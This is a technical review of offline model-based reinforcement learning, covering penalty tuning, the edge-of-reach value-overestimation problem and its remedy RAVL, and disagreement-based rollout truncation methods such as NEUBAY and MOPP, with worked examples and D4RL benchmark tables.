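A user cannot choose λ from the learned model alone. If the user compares policies by their simulated return, the policy trained with no penalty should score highest, because it was trained to maximise that return. Comparing the best penalised returns does not help, since they can only fall as λ rises. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (2026) reports that, for the same four-legged robot, a larger λ narrowed the gap between the reward in the learned model and the reward in a physics simulator, but also lowered the reward in the learned model. An offline user would see this drop in reward but could not measure the gap.

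Lu and colleagues' automatic rule sets λ without new interaction, but someone still has to choose the target penalty. The right target depends on how harmful the errors are and how large the rewards are, and neither can be inferred from a signal's average size.

Another approach is to estimate a policy's real return from the data. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents SOReL, which maintains a probability distribution over dynamics models that fit the data. SOReL runs policies in models drawn from this distribution and uses the policies' predicted performance to select settings. A companion method, TOReL, extends this tuning to other offline algorithms. In experiments, the two methods gave reliable performance estimates and greatly reduced the need for online tuning. Both still need the distribution to include models that are accurate in the states the policy visits. If every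 plausible model makes the same error, the estimated return will contain that error.

A third possibility is to put off choosing λ. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces HiP3, which trains a pool of policies with different balances between predicted return and uncertainty, then chooses among them when interaction with the environment becomes possible. The researchers found that cautious policies did better when the real task matched the data, while policies that favoured predicted return did better when the dynamics and rewards had changed. No single λ chosen in advance would therefore suit both situations.

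Training one policy for each of several values of λ can miss useful compromises. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Predicted return | Total uncertainty | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 20 − 10λ |
| B | 14 | 5 | 14 − 5λ |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Neither A nor C is better than B in both respects, so a user might reasonably want B. But no value of λ selects B, because B beats A only if λ is above 1.2 and beats C only if λ is below 0.8.

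HiP3 therefore treats predicted return and low uncertainty as separate objectives. It trains a policy towards each of a series of target ratios between them, with a separate value estimate for each objective. If a policy strays too far from its target ratio, training improves the neglected objective. Otherwise, training aims to improve both objectives while keeping the ratio close to the target. HiP3 then discards any policy that is worse than another on both objectives.

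Once online, HiP3 tests its pool of policies in the environment and keeps a few of the best. At every step, a selection rule picks one of them based on the current state and the rewards received so far, and the chosen policy continues to learn. After 100,000 online steps, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the original D4RL tasks and 77.3 on versions with altered dynamics and rewards. MBPO, trained from scratch for the same number of online steps, averaged 71.9 and 59.4.

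On four of the altered tasks, HiP3 scored 82.1, compared with 62.6 for a pool of five policies trained with fixed weights and the same training budget. This supports the argument against relying on a few values of λ. When the researchers replaced the initial tests in the environment with fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a policy's return by bootstrapping from recorded transitions, the score fell only to 78.4. However, both HiP3 scores come after 100,000 steps of online learning, which could correct a poor initial ranking. They do not show that a user could pick the right policy from the pool and deploy it without further interaction.

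## Why uncertainty penalties fail when the model is perfect

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when policies were trained in a perfect model with no penalty, scores collapsed on most of the hopper and walker2d datasets. This suggests that model error is not the only problem. MOReL and MOPO both start from the idea that a policy trained in a learned model fails because the model is wrong. If that were the whole explanation, a perfect model would need no safeguard and would give the best scores. MOPO's theorem also implies this, since it guarantees an optimal policy when there is no model error and no penalty.

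### Swapping in the true dynamics

D4RL's tasks run in a simulator, so researchers can use the simulator as the dynamics model. Sims and colleagues did this and kept everything else the same, including training soft actor-critic on short rollouts from recorded states.

They compared the results with those of MOBILE, a later method in MOPO's style that penalises disagreement between the models about the Bellman target. With the true dynamics, the models don't disagree, so this penalty is zero. MOPO's penalty is also zero, because the robots are deterministic and a perfect model predicts no spread. Methods that differ only in their penalty then become the same algorithm, so one set of runs gives the results for all of them.

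The table gives MOBILE's D4RL scores with learned models, followed by the scores with the true dynamics.

| Data | Hopper: learned / true | Halfcheetah: learned / true | Walker2d: learned / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 106.6 / 17.2 | 74.6 / 72.2 | 87.7 / 7.2 |
| Medium-replay | 103.9 / 71.5 | 71.7 / 72.2 | 89.9 / 7.9 |
| Medium-expert | 112.6 / 6.1 | 108.2 / 84.9 | 115.2 / 7.7 |

The average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. On walker2d, no policy did much better than a random one. On halfcheetah's medium and medium-replay data the scores hardly changed, which fits an earlier result from Yu and colleagues, who removed MOPO's penalty on the medium-replay data and got the same average return. (Sims and colleagues print a 7% fall for halfcheetah's medium data, but 74.6 to 72.2 is about 3%. The two 72.2 entries also have the same standard deviation, 4.1, so one of them may be a copying error.)

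The researchers also mixed the learned model's predictions with the true ones in different proportions, using walker2d's medium-expert data. MOPO failed as the predictions became more accurate, even when the researchers tuned the penalty weight λ over values from 1 to 200. With the true dynamics, the penalty is zero for every λ, so tuning cannot help.

### States that rollouts reach only at the last step

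A rollout of k steps visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ and produces k transitions. For each transition, the Bellman update corrects the value estimate at the starting state using the estimate at the next state. The last state, sₖ, starts no transition, so the rollout uses its value estimate without correcting it. This does no harm if other rollouts visit sₖ before their last step, because their updates will correct the estimate.

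Some states never get that correction. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if, starting from the recorded states,

- some policy can reach it at step k, and
- no policy can reach it at any earlier step.

The published definition covers only steps 1 to k − 1, but "earlier" must also include step 0, because training corrects the values of the recorded states too.

Suppose the states are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the two actions are to stay or to move up by one. The data contain only states 0 and 1, and rollouts start from these states and last two steps. A rollout can reach 3 only on its last step, so transitions start from 0, 1 and 2, but never from 3.

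Staying at 0 earns 0.2 per step and everything else earns nothing, so the best policy stays at 0 for a return of 20. The true value of state 3 is zero, but suppose the value network's random starting weights happen to give it 50. With γ = 0.99, the targets for moving up are

- from 2 to 3: 0 + 0.99 × 50 = 49.5
- from 1 to 2: 0 + 0.99 × 49.5 ≈ 49.0
- from 0 to 1: 0 + 0.99 × 49.0 ≈ 48.5

The policy leaves state 0 and earns nothing, even though the model predicted every move and every reward correctly. More rollouts would not help, because none of them would include an action from state 3. Rollouts of three steps would correct the error at state 3, but they would not include an action from state 4, so the same problem would occur there.

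Discounting reduces errors only slightly over short rollouts. Sims and colleagues show that an error of ε in the value estimate at step k can add as much as γᵏ⁻ᵗε to the estimate at step t. With γ = 0.99, about 95% of an error at the end of a five-step rollout can reach the recorded state where the rollout began.

In the example, the overestimate never exceeds 50. With a neural network, it can grow without limit. The same weights produce the values of all states, so raising the estimate at state 2 usually raises the estimate at state 3. If the network always values state 3 at 5% more than state 2, each update multiplies the value of state 2 by 0.99 × 1.05 = 1.0395. After 500 updates, the value is about 260 million times larger.

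Model-free offline methods have a similar problem with actions. Their Bellman targets include the values of actions that the new policy would choose but the behaviour policy never took, so nothing in the data corrects those values. Simulated rollouts largely remove this problem because the current policy chooses every action. Cutting the rollouts short brings the problem back for states. A rollout that terminates, for example because the robot falls, does not cause the problem, since its last target is the reward alone.

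For a robot with continuous joint angles, the strict definition covers too many states. If rollouts last one step, every predicted state that is not in the data is edge-of-reach. Most of these states are harmless because training has corrected the values of nearly identical states, and the network generalises from those. The harm depends on how far a state is from the states whose values training corrects, which the definition does not measure.

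### Exploding values and ordinary rewards

To find out what goes wrong on D4RL, Sims and colleagues also trained policies in the usual learned models with no penalty. On walker2d's medium-expert data, the value estimates grew beyond 10¹⁰. Yet the rewards in the learned model were ordinary and close to those from the real simulator.

| Data | Reward per step in the model | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
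| Halfcheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

A policy's true return inside any model is at most the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. When γ = 0.99, a reward of 10 at every step forever gives a return of 1,000, and a return of 10¹⁰ would require about 10⁸ per step. Model exploitation cannot produce such numbers. The false leap in the two-legged robot example was overrated by 198, and no chain of false leaps could take the total past the limit. The exploding estimates were therefore wrong even as estimates of what the policy would earn in the learned model.

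This leaves open whether edge-of-reach states were responsible, since value estimates can become unstable for other reasons. A small artificial task gives more direct evidence. An agent moves a point on a plane, and each action is added to the point's position. Episodes start inside a square and last 30 steps, but training uses 10-step rollouts with the true dynamics.

The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began moving toward positions it had never tried. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and the value estimates exploded. The final policy went to an arbitrary place at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

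Sims and colleagues then repeated the training with the correct values in place of the estimates at edge-of-reach states. This changed the values at only 0.4% of the states used in training, and the policy learned the task, which isolates the errors at those states as the cause of the earlier failure. The same test cannot be run on the D4RL robot tasks because nobody knows the correct values for a walking robot. The evidence there is that training collapses in a similar way and that the rewards are ordinary.

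A more recent paper, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, also supports this explanation. It trains policies in learned models without a penalty and ends each rollout when the models' disagreement passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold from the largest disagreement in the data to the 90th percentile shortened the rollouts, but the average score over twelve D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and value estimates were far above the returns the policies achieved. If prediction errors were the main danger, stopping earlier should have improved the score.

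### How the penalties hid the problem

Sims and colleagues argue that earlier methods with short rollouts worked because their uncertainty penalties accidentally suppressed the overestimated values. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, where model uncertainty also tends to be higher. A penalty on uncertain transitions therefore discourages the policy from going to these states, even if the model's predictions there are accurate.

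In the number-line example, suppose the move from 2 to 3 carries a penalty of 2, and the network again values state 3 at 5% more than state 2. Each update now multiplies the value of the move by 1.0395 and subtracts 2. These effects cancel when the value is about 51. A value that starts at 40 shrinks with every update until staying put looks better, while one that starts at 60 grows without limit. Whether a modest penalty prevents an explosion can therefore depend on the network's starting weights, which would make results vary between random seeds.

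The researchers compared MOPO's penalty with the spread among several value networks' estimates, which is large at states whose values training has not corrected. The correlation was 0.49 on hopper's medium-replay data, 0.43 on walker2d's medium-expert data and 0.27 on halfcheetah's medium data. Squaring these correlations, the penalty accounts for between 7% and 24% of the variation in the spread. This makes an accidental benefit plausible, but it is weak evidence for the stronger claim that the penalties mainly prevent overestimation at the edge.

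Uncorrected values at the edge could also explain plain MBPO's low scores on hopper and walker2d, which looked like model exploitation. Lu and colleagues greatly improved MOPO's score on hopper's medium-expert data using a much larger λ and longer rollouts. A larger penalty keeps the policy away from the edge, and longer rollouts reduce the weight of the final, uncorrected value, so both changes would have helped even if the models had made no errors.

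Relying on this accident is risky because the protection shrinks as the model improves. An engineer who collects more data and trains a better ensemble will get smaller penalties everywhere, including at the edge, and may end up with a worse policy. Without access to the real environment, the engineer could not detect the failure by measuring returns.

In a stochastic environment, MOPO's penalty would not vanish even with a perfect model, because it measures learned variance. But it would be largest where outcomes are most random, and there is no reason to expect those states to be at the edge of reach.

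### RAVL: pessimism where the value networks disagree

Sims and colleagues propose a method that needs no model uncertainty, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL). It removes the dynamics penalty and trains N value networks from different random starts. Each of them learns from the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))

At states whose values training corrects, the networks learn from the same targets and their values converge, so taking the minimum changes little. At edge-of-reach states, each network's value depends on its starting weights and how it generalises, so the values can differ. If four networks give state 3 on the number line values of 50, 20, −10 and −40, the target for moving there is 0.99 × −40 = −39.6, and the policy avoids that state.

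RAVL's value networks can disagree even when the dynamics are known perfectly, because they may not have been trained on actions taken from a given state. But if they all make the same mistake, their agreement hides it, as it would in an ensemble of dynamics models. RAVL therefore adds a training term from EDAC, a model-free method, to make the networks differ more. It uses ten networks on every D4RL dataset except hopper's medium-expert data, where it uses 30.

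In the artificial task, the networks disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as training with the correct values inserted. On D4RL, it did not collapse with the true dynamics:

| Data | Hopper: learned / true | Halfcheetah: learned / true | Walker2d: learned / true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 90.6 / 101.6 | 78.7 / 76.4 | 86.3 / 101.2 |
| Medium-replay | 103.1 / 101.1 | 74.9 / 77.3 | 83.0 / 86.4 |
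| Medium-expert | 110.1 / 107.2 | 102.1 / 109.3 | 115.5 / 103.5 |

RAVL averages 96.0 with the true dynamics, compared with 38.5 for the procedure without value pessimism. The comparison slightly favours RAVL because the researchers chose a new weight for its diversity term for the true dynamics, while the penalty methods had no setting left to tune. The chosen weights ranged from 1 on halfcheetah to 200 on walker2d's medium-expert data. An offline user would have to find them without testing policies.

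RAVL averages 93.8 with learned models, so perfect predictions add only about two points. The learned models were already nearly good enough for rollouts this short (one step on the hopper and walker2d datasets in the table, five on halfcheetah).

### Whether the argument reaches MOReL

Sims and colleagues say their result shows that all existing methods based on dynamics uncertainty fail, including MOReL. They list MOReL's disagreement signal as a penalty, although MOReL uses it only to decide when to halt. They are right that the signal becomes zero under the true dynamics, so no episode would enter HALT.

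Without HALT, MOReL still differs from the algorithm that collapsed. Kidambi and colleagues start its simulated episodes of 400 or 500 steps from the task's own starting states, as estimated from the data, and the planner improves the policy using the episodes' returns. Sims and colleagues write that, under the true dynamics, the failing procedure differs from online reinforcement learning only in its use of short rollouts from recorded states. MOReL would therefore be close to ordinary online learning in the simulator, and there is little reason to expect that to fail.

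Even if the planner added an estimated value at the end of each episode, discounting would give the estimate little weight in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, the estimate shrinks to 95% of its original size after 5 steps, 1.8% after 400 and 0.7% after 500.

An episode that does enter HALT is also safe, because it ends with a fixed penalty and no estimated value of an unfamiliar state is used in the calculation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* gives this as the reason MOReL can plan so far ahead despite severe accumulated errors, while MOPO, which keeps using estimated values in uncertain regions, is limited to short rollouts.

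Neither research group ran MOReL with the true dynamics. The closest test is the hopper experiment in which Kidambi and colleagues turned off halting in the learned model. The real return was about 22% lower than at the best threshold but did not collapse. The experiment by Sims and colleagues therefore applies to penalty methods that combine short rollouts with bootstrapping, such as MOPO and MOBILE, and not to MOReL as published.

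MOReL is exempt more because of its long episodes than because of its halting rule. A perfect model never triggers a halting rule added to five-step rollouts, so every rollout that does not reach a terminal state is cut off and ends with an estimated value. Fang and colleagues' energy-based method has this design, and removing its penalty on disagreement between value estimates lowered its scores much more than removing its halting rule. We would expect this pattern if overestimated values at the ends of rollouts did more damage than bad predictions.

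### Where models are less accurate

Sims and colleagues acknowledge that dynamics models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, which is why the edge-of-reach problem dominates there. In tasks that are harder to model, prediction errors and uncorrected value estimates would both matter, and they leave open how to balance the two remedies. In their own experiments on robots that see through a camera, they kept a penalty on model disagreement alongside RAVL's value pessimism because it improved scores. The combination averaged 37.6 over eight datasets, against 35.5 for the same method without RAVL, a small gain given how much the scores varied between seeds.

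In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested MBPO in online learning on 15 simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. With learned models, it never improved on a random policy in six tasks. They then chose six tasks, including some of these failures, and replaced the learned model with the real simulator, a perfect model, for one-step rollouts. MBPO learned in tasks where it had failed completely, but in four of the six chosen tasks it still did not consistently learn as efficiently as soft actor-critic without model-generated data.

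Removing model error helped here, though not enough, whereas on D4RL it caused a collapse. One likely reason for the difference is that an online learner visits the states it overrates. In the number-line example, it would walk to state 3, record the visit and start later rollouts from there, which would soon correct the false value of 50. The online failures also had other causes. With learned models, the value estimates were often far too low, and periodically resetting the policy and value networks fixed the failure on some tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not test for edge-of-reach states, and their experiments do not show how often a perfect model would cause a collapse on offline data outside D4RL.

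## Cutting simulated rollouts short without punishing the policy

A learner can also use disagreement only to decide where to stop a simulated rollout. It ends the rollout when disagreement passes a threshold, but still counts the estimated value of the last state. This is truncation, which is also the right way to handle a time limit in a real episode. MOReL's HALT state instead works as a termination, because its low reward replaces whatever value the last state might have had.

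Suppose a rollout earns a reward of 2 at each of three steps, the models' disagreement then passes the threshold, and the value network estimates the last state at 120. Staying in familiar states is worth 100. With γ = 0.99, the three discounted rewards add up to 5.9 and the last state contributes 97% of its estimated value, or 116.4, so the rollout's estimated return is about 122.

| How the rollout ends | Value of the last state | Total |
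|---|---|---|
| Termination in HALT, at −1 per step | −100 | −91.1 |
| Termination with no further reward | 0 | 5.9 |
| Truncation | 120 | 122.4 |

The policy avoids the uncertain state under both kinds of termination but enters it under truncation. If the value network had estimated the last state at 80, the total would be 83.6 and the policy would stay in familiar states. The break-even estimate is about 97, no matter how strongly the models disagree.

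Truncation also avoids the problem that a HALT reward of zero causes when rewards are negative. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and staying in familiar states gives a total of −100. If a rollout is truncated after three steps and the value of the remaining steps is correctly estimated at −97, its total is also −3 − 97 = −100, so the policy has no reason to prefer one over the other.

The drawback is that the policy's choice now depends on the value estimate for the last state. If that state is edge-of-reach, training never corrects the estimate.

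### Truncation to keep rollouts short

Earlier methods used truncation mainly to limit model error. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) developed MACURA for online learning in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*. MBPO lengthens all its rollouts on a schedule, but a model can be accurate in some regions and poor in others at the same time. MACURA therefore compares the ensemble's predictions at every simulated step. If they differ too much, it discards the prediction and ends the rollout.

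MACURA's signal compares each pair of models with a Gaussian that lies between them. If two models predict the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the signal for one state variable is d²/(8σ²). A gap of 0.9 gives 10.1 when σ is 0.1 but only 0.4 when σ is 0.5, so the signal stays low when the gap is small compared with the predicted noise. MACURA sets the threshold by taking the 95th percentile of the signal over the first steps of each batch of rollouts, averaging it over all batches so far, and multiplying the average by a user-tuned factor.

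MACURA also caps rollouts at 10 steps because small errors add up. Its theorem bounds the gap between simulated and real return over a rollout. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and a model error of 0.01 at every step, the bound is about 1 for 10 steps and 192 for 500 steps. The discounted return over 500 steps is at most 99, so the theorem doesn't justify long rollouts.

On a simulated humanoid, training became unstable when the tuned factor was too high or too low. Model exploitation would explain the instability with a high factor. With a low factor, Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that very strict truncation leaves a narrow set of simulated data, to which the value networks overfit. Uncorrected values at the ends of very short rollouts could also cause instability in this case.

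TATU adds up uncertainty along the rollout and stops when the total exceeds a limit. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set that limit to a fraction of the largest uncertainty in the data. If the limit is half that maximum and each step's uncertainty is a fifth of the maximum, the rollout stops at the third step (ignoring discounting), whereas a rule that applied the same limit to each step separately would never stop it.

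TATU is only partly an example of truncation by disagreement. It uses MOPO's learned variance, which Zhang and colleagues chose after seeing that it performed about as well as the largest pairwise difference between the models' predictions. It also keeps a reward penalty at every step, and its theoretical version subtracts a further amount where the rollout stops.

### Why a longer rollout relies less on its last value

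Applying the Bellman update along a rollout of H steps gives its first state the value

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴ Q(s_H, a_H)

The rewards come from the dynamics model and the last term comes from the value network. Suppose each simulated reward is too high by b and the last value is too high by ε. The total error is then

b(1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹) + γᴴε = b/(1 − γ) + γᴴ [ε − b/(1 − γ)]

A longer rollout reduces this error whenever ε is greater than b/(1 − γ). If rewards are too high by 0.05 and the last value by 50, then b/(1 − γ) is 5 and longer rollouts help:

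| Rollout length | Error from rewards | Error from last value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.2 | 47.5 | 47.8 |
| 64 steps | 2.4 | 26.3 | 28.7 |
| 256 steps | 4.6 | 3.8 | 8.4 |
| 512 steps | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

States near the end of a long rollout still depend heavily on the last value, but the last five states make up only about 1% of a 512-step rollout. A 5-step rollout updates only five states, so all of them depend heavily on that value.

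The calculation assumes a constant reward error. But prediction errors can grow with every step, and a rollout that has diverged from the real dynamics may produce rewards that are wrong by far more than 0.05. Rollouts need to be long, but they also need to stop before the model's predictions become unreliable.

### NEUBAY

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026) uses disagreement for this purpose. Its method, NEUBAY, takes its name from "neutral Bayesian". In Bayesian terms, the data leave a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the worlds that could have produced them. NEUBAY approximates the posterior with an ensemble of N models and gives each one equal probability. It then looks for the policy with the highest average return across them:

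maximise (1/N) Σ Jᵢ(π)

where Jᵢ(π) is the policy's return in model i. A fully pessimistic method would maximise the lowest of these returns instead.

NEUBAY first trains 128 models and keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out transitions. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random point in a recorded episode and give the policy the whole episode up to that point.
2. Pick one model and continue the episode in it until the rollout stops.
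3. Update the policy and the value networks on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, with no uncertainty penalty.

MBPO picks a new model for every prediction, whereas NEUBAY keeps the same one for the whole rollout, so each rollout takes place in one consistent world. The policy is not given the identity of this world. It includes a recurrent neural network that summarises all earlier states, actions and rewards, and it can learn to infer from this summary how the world behaves. Its parameters stay fixed after training, but its behaviour can still change during an episode as the network updates its summary.

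The disagreement signal is the standard deviation of the models' mean predictions. NEUBAY computes it for every recorded state-action pair and uses a quantile ζ of these values as the threshold for stopping a rollout. The default, ζ = 1, sets the threshold to the largest disagreement in the data, which resembles the setting that gave MOReL its best real return on hopper. A rollout also stops when the robot falls or the episode reaches its time limit, but NEUBAY drops the value of the last state only after a fall.

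The choice of quantile strongly affects rollout length. If simulated steps resembled the recorded ones and alarms were independent, a threshold at the 90th percentile would stop a rollout after 10 steps on average, and one at the 99.9th percentile after 1,000. In the experiments, the 90th percentile gave rollouts of roughly 1 to 10 steps. With ζ = 1, the upper quartile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps on 21 of the 23 datasets with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The longest rollouts on those datasets ran for 256 to 1,000 steps.

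Rollouts this long also require a more stable model. NEUBAY's networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the internal features to a fixed length before the last layer. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the start grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. In tests on 18 combinations of training and evaluation data, the worst prediction errors exploded in 16 without layer normalisation and in none with it.

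### How much disagreement contributes

The researchers also replaced the disagreement threshold with fixed rollout lengths. The following results are averages of their scores for the running robots. NeoRL is a second collection of offline datasets, recorded from less varied policies than D4RL's.

| Rollout length | D4RL (12 datasets) | NeoRL (9 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 10 steps | 24.8 | 23.2 |
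| 256 steps | 70.6 | 62.8 |
| Set by disagreement | 80.1 | 64.7 |

Most of the gain comes from longer rollouts. Going from 10 to 256 steps adds about 46 points on D4RL and 40 on NeoRL, while stopping when the models disagree too much adds another 9.5 and 2. The comparison favours the disagreement threshold somewhat, because the researchers tuned the other settings with it in place.

Setting the threshold too low does far more harm than using no threshold. The policy scored 5 or less on 16 of 28 datasets with the threshold at the 90th percentile, on 6 at the 99th, and on none at the 99.9th. In MOReL, a false alarm makes the policy lose some return that it could have earned safely. A false alarm in NEUBAY makes training rely on an uncorrected value, and enough of them can ruin the policy.

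ADM-v2, a method developed at the same time, combines rollouts of up to 1,000 steps with an uncertainty penalty. Its long rollouts helped most under strong penalties and could lower scores under weak ones. The NEUBAY paper takes this as a reason to stop rollouts adaptively when there is no penalty.

### An arm nobody has pulled

The argument for neutrality is easiest to see in a two-armed bandit, a decision problem with two options and no changing state. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. Arm 1 gives the same reward with unknown probability p. The data contain 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1, and the policy will have 100 pulls.

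An ensemble of reward models trained on these data agreed about arm 0 but disagreed about arm 1, and its uncertainty was about ten times larger for arm 1. Suppose the uncertainties are 0.03 and 0.3, and the models' average predictions are 0.5 for arm 0 and 0.7 for arm 1. A penalised learner then compares 0.5 − 0.03λ with 0.7 − 0.3λ. For any λ above 0.74, it chooses arm 0 on every pull, even if arm 1 actually gives a reward 99% of the time.

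The neutral policy trains in many worlds, and arm 1 is good in some and bad in others. It learns to try arm 1 a few times and then keep to whichever arm looks better. Suppose five pulls are enough to tell which is better. If p is 0.01, the trial lowers the policy's reward by 5 × 0.49, or about 2.5, from 50 to 47.5. If p is 0.99, its reward is 99. If both cases are equally likely, the average is about 73, compared with 50 for always pulling arm 0. The policy needs memory to do this, because it has to act on the results of the trial.

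In the researchers' tests with five values of p from 0.01 to 0.99, the neutral policy did slightly worse than the penalised policy when arm 1 was the worse arm, and much better when arm 1 was clearly the better arm. They also prove that the neutral policy can beat the worst-case policy by a definite margin. The proof constructs a particular bandit, so it shows that such problems exist but not how common they are.

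### When one trial costs too much

The trial does little harm in the bandit because a bad pull loses at most 1 and the policy can then return to arm 0. A walking robot that tries an unfamiliar leap may fall and break, and a patient given an untested dose may die. What the policy learns from either mistake comes too late to help in the same episode.

A neutral policy can account for such losses if the models predict them. Suppose trying arm 1 carried a 1% chance of losing 10,000. If the models predicted this risk, the expected loss of at least 100 would outweigh the average gain of 23, so a neutral policy would also stay with arm 0. But the data contain no pulls of arm 1, so the models have no example of the loss. If none of the 100 models predicts it, the average doesn't include it, and the policy tries arm 1.

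The case for neutrality therefore depends on how well the ensemble represents the possible outcomes, including rare ones. Pessimism depends less on this, because a large enough penalty keeps the policy on arm 0 as long as the models disagree about arm 1, even if none of them predicts the danger. The researchers accept that neutrality does not suit every use and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties in safety-critical domains.

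### Where neutrality wins and loses

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* tests NEUBAY on 33 datasets. These include the running robots, Adroit, in which a robotic hand handles objects, and AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only by reaching a goal in a maze. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with the best average among rival methods that use a dynamics model.

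| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best model-based rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL running robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin, but its average on each of the four groups of tasks was lower than the best rival's. The researchers also sorted the datasets by the quality and variety of the recorded behaviour, and counted how often NEUBAY was the best method or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

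| Recorded behaviour | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow | 15 | 3 |

This roughly fits the bandit argument. A policy gains little by staying close to poor recorded behaviour, but when the behaviour is good and narrow, most departures from it are worse and the models have little data on them. However, the count favours methods with erratic results. On hopper's random data, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5 between seeds, so a test on six seeds could hardly distinguish it from the best score of 33.4.

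Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a more direct comparison. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, the average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with a moderate one and 57.4 with the largest. Scores on individual datasets changed much more. A moderate penalty raised the score on hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, as expected from the argument about narrow data. But a small penalty also doubled the score on hopper's random data, to 48.2, and every penalty lowered the average on AntMaze, where most of the data are narrow. Data quality and variety are therefore not enough to predict which approach will work.

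On running robots, the benefit comes mainly from long rollouts and has little to do with adapting during the episode, as the policy does when it tries the other arm in the bandit example. Without memory, the policy averaged 75.8 on D4RL and 66.8 on NeoRL, and the NeoRL score was slightly higher than with memory. Memory was essential in AntMaze, where removing it cut the average on the four solvable datasets from 43.2 to 1.3.

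The researchers tuned two settings for each dataset by running policies in the real simulator, so NEUBAY shares this weakness with MOReL and MOPO.

### A posterior that leans towards bad news

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses a posterior over dynamics models in each value update, but deliberately tilts it towards models that predict poor outcomes. The method, PhyB, draws N models from a larger pool. For each state and action, it computes the value qᵢ that model i predicts for the next state and keeps the k models with the lowest values. It weights these in proportion to exp(−qᵢ/λ), where a larger λ makes the weights more even, and uses the weighted average in the Bellman update.

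Suppose five models predict next-state values of 100, 120, 150, 180 and 200. With k = 3 and λ = 20, the lowest three get weights of 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, which gives a weighted average of 108. A neutral learner would use 150 and a worst-case learner would use 100. Raising k makes the estimate less pessimistic, while drawing more models with k fixed makes it more pessimistic, because the lowest three of many predictions tend to be lower than the lowest three of a few.

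In PhyB, differences between the models matter only where they change the predicted value, and PhyB has no threshold on disagreement about the next state. A difference in predicted value is closer to the quantity in MOPO's telescoping lemma than the distance between predictions is. But if all the models share an error, their values will share it too, and the weights cannot remove it.

Lin and colleagues describe their objective as a lower bound on the real return if the true dynamics are certain to be among the models. But their inequality is weaker, because it allows the objective to exceed the real return by up to λγ log k/(1 − γ) on average, which is about 109 when λ = 1, k = 3 and γ = 0.99. This margin disappears only when k is 1 or λ approaches zero, which brings back the worst case. Lin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on D4RL and on tasks with random dynamics, using fixed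 settings.

### Checking the ensemble before every action

In MOReL, MOPO and NEUBAY, the ensemble does its work before the policy meets the real environment. NEUBAY's policy can adapt through its memory, but no one measures the models' disagreement while it acts. A planner can keep the ensemble in use throughout. Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, present MOPP, which chooses each real action as follows:

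1. From the robot's current state, simulate 100 or more candidate trajectories, most of them 2 to 10 steps long. The actions vary around those that the behaviour policy would take.
2. Discard every trajectory in which the largest pairwise disagreement exceeds a threshold at any step. The threshold is the 85th percentile of disagreement in the data.
3. Add up the simulated rewards of each remaining trajectory and the estimated value of its last state.
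4. Average the trajectories' first actions, giving more weight to those with higher totals, and carry out the result. Then observe the new state and start again.

Discarding a trajectory removes its early rewards along with the step where the models disagree, so the planner only has to compare the remaining trajectories and needs no HALT reward or penalty weight. Because the planner starts from the robot's current state, disagreement can also influence what the robot does after an unexpected push, which is not possible in MOReL.

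But MOPP always chooses an action, even when all 100 candidate trajectories exceed the threshold. If fewer than 20% pass, it adds back those with the lowest total disagreement until it reaches 20%. In tests on walker2d's medium-expert data, pruning helped when the candidate actions varied moderately, but lost its effect when they varied so much that most trajectories were bad. Very strict or very loose thresholds lowered the return.

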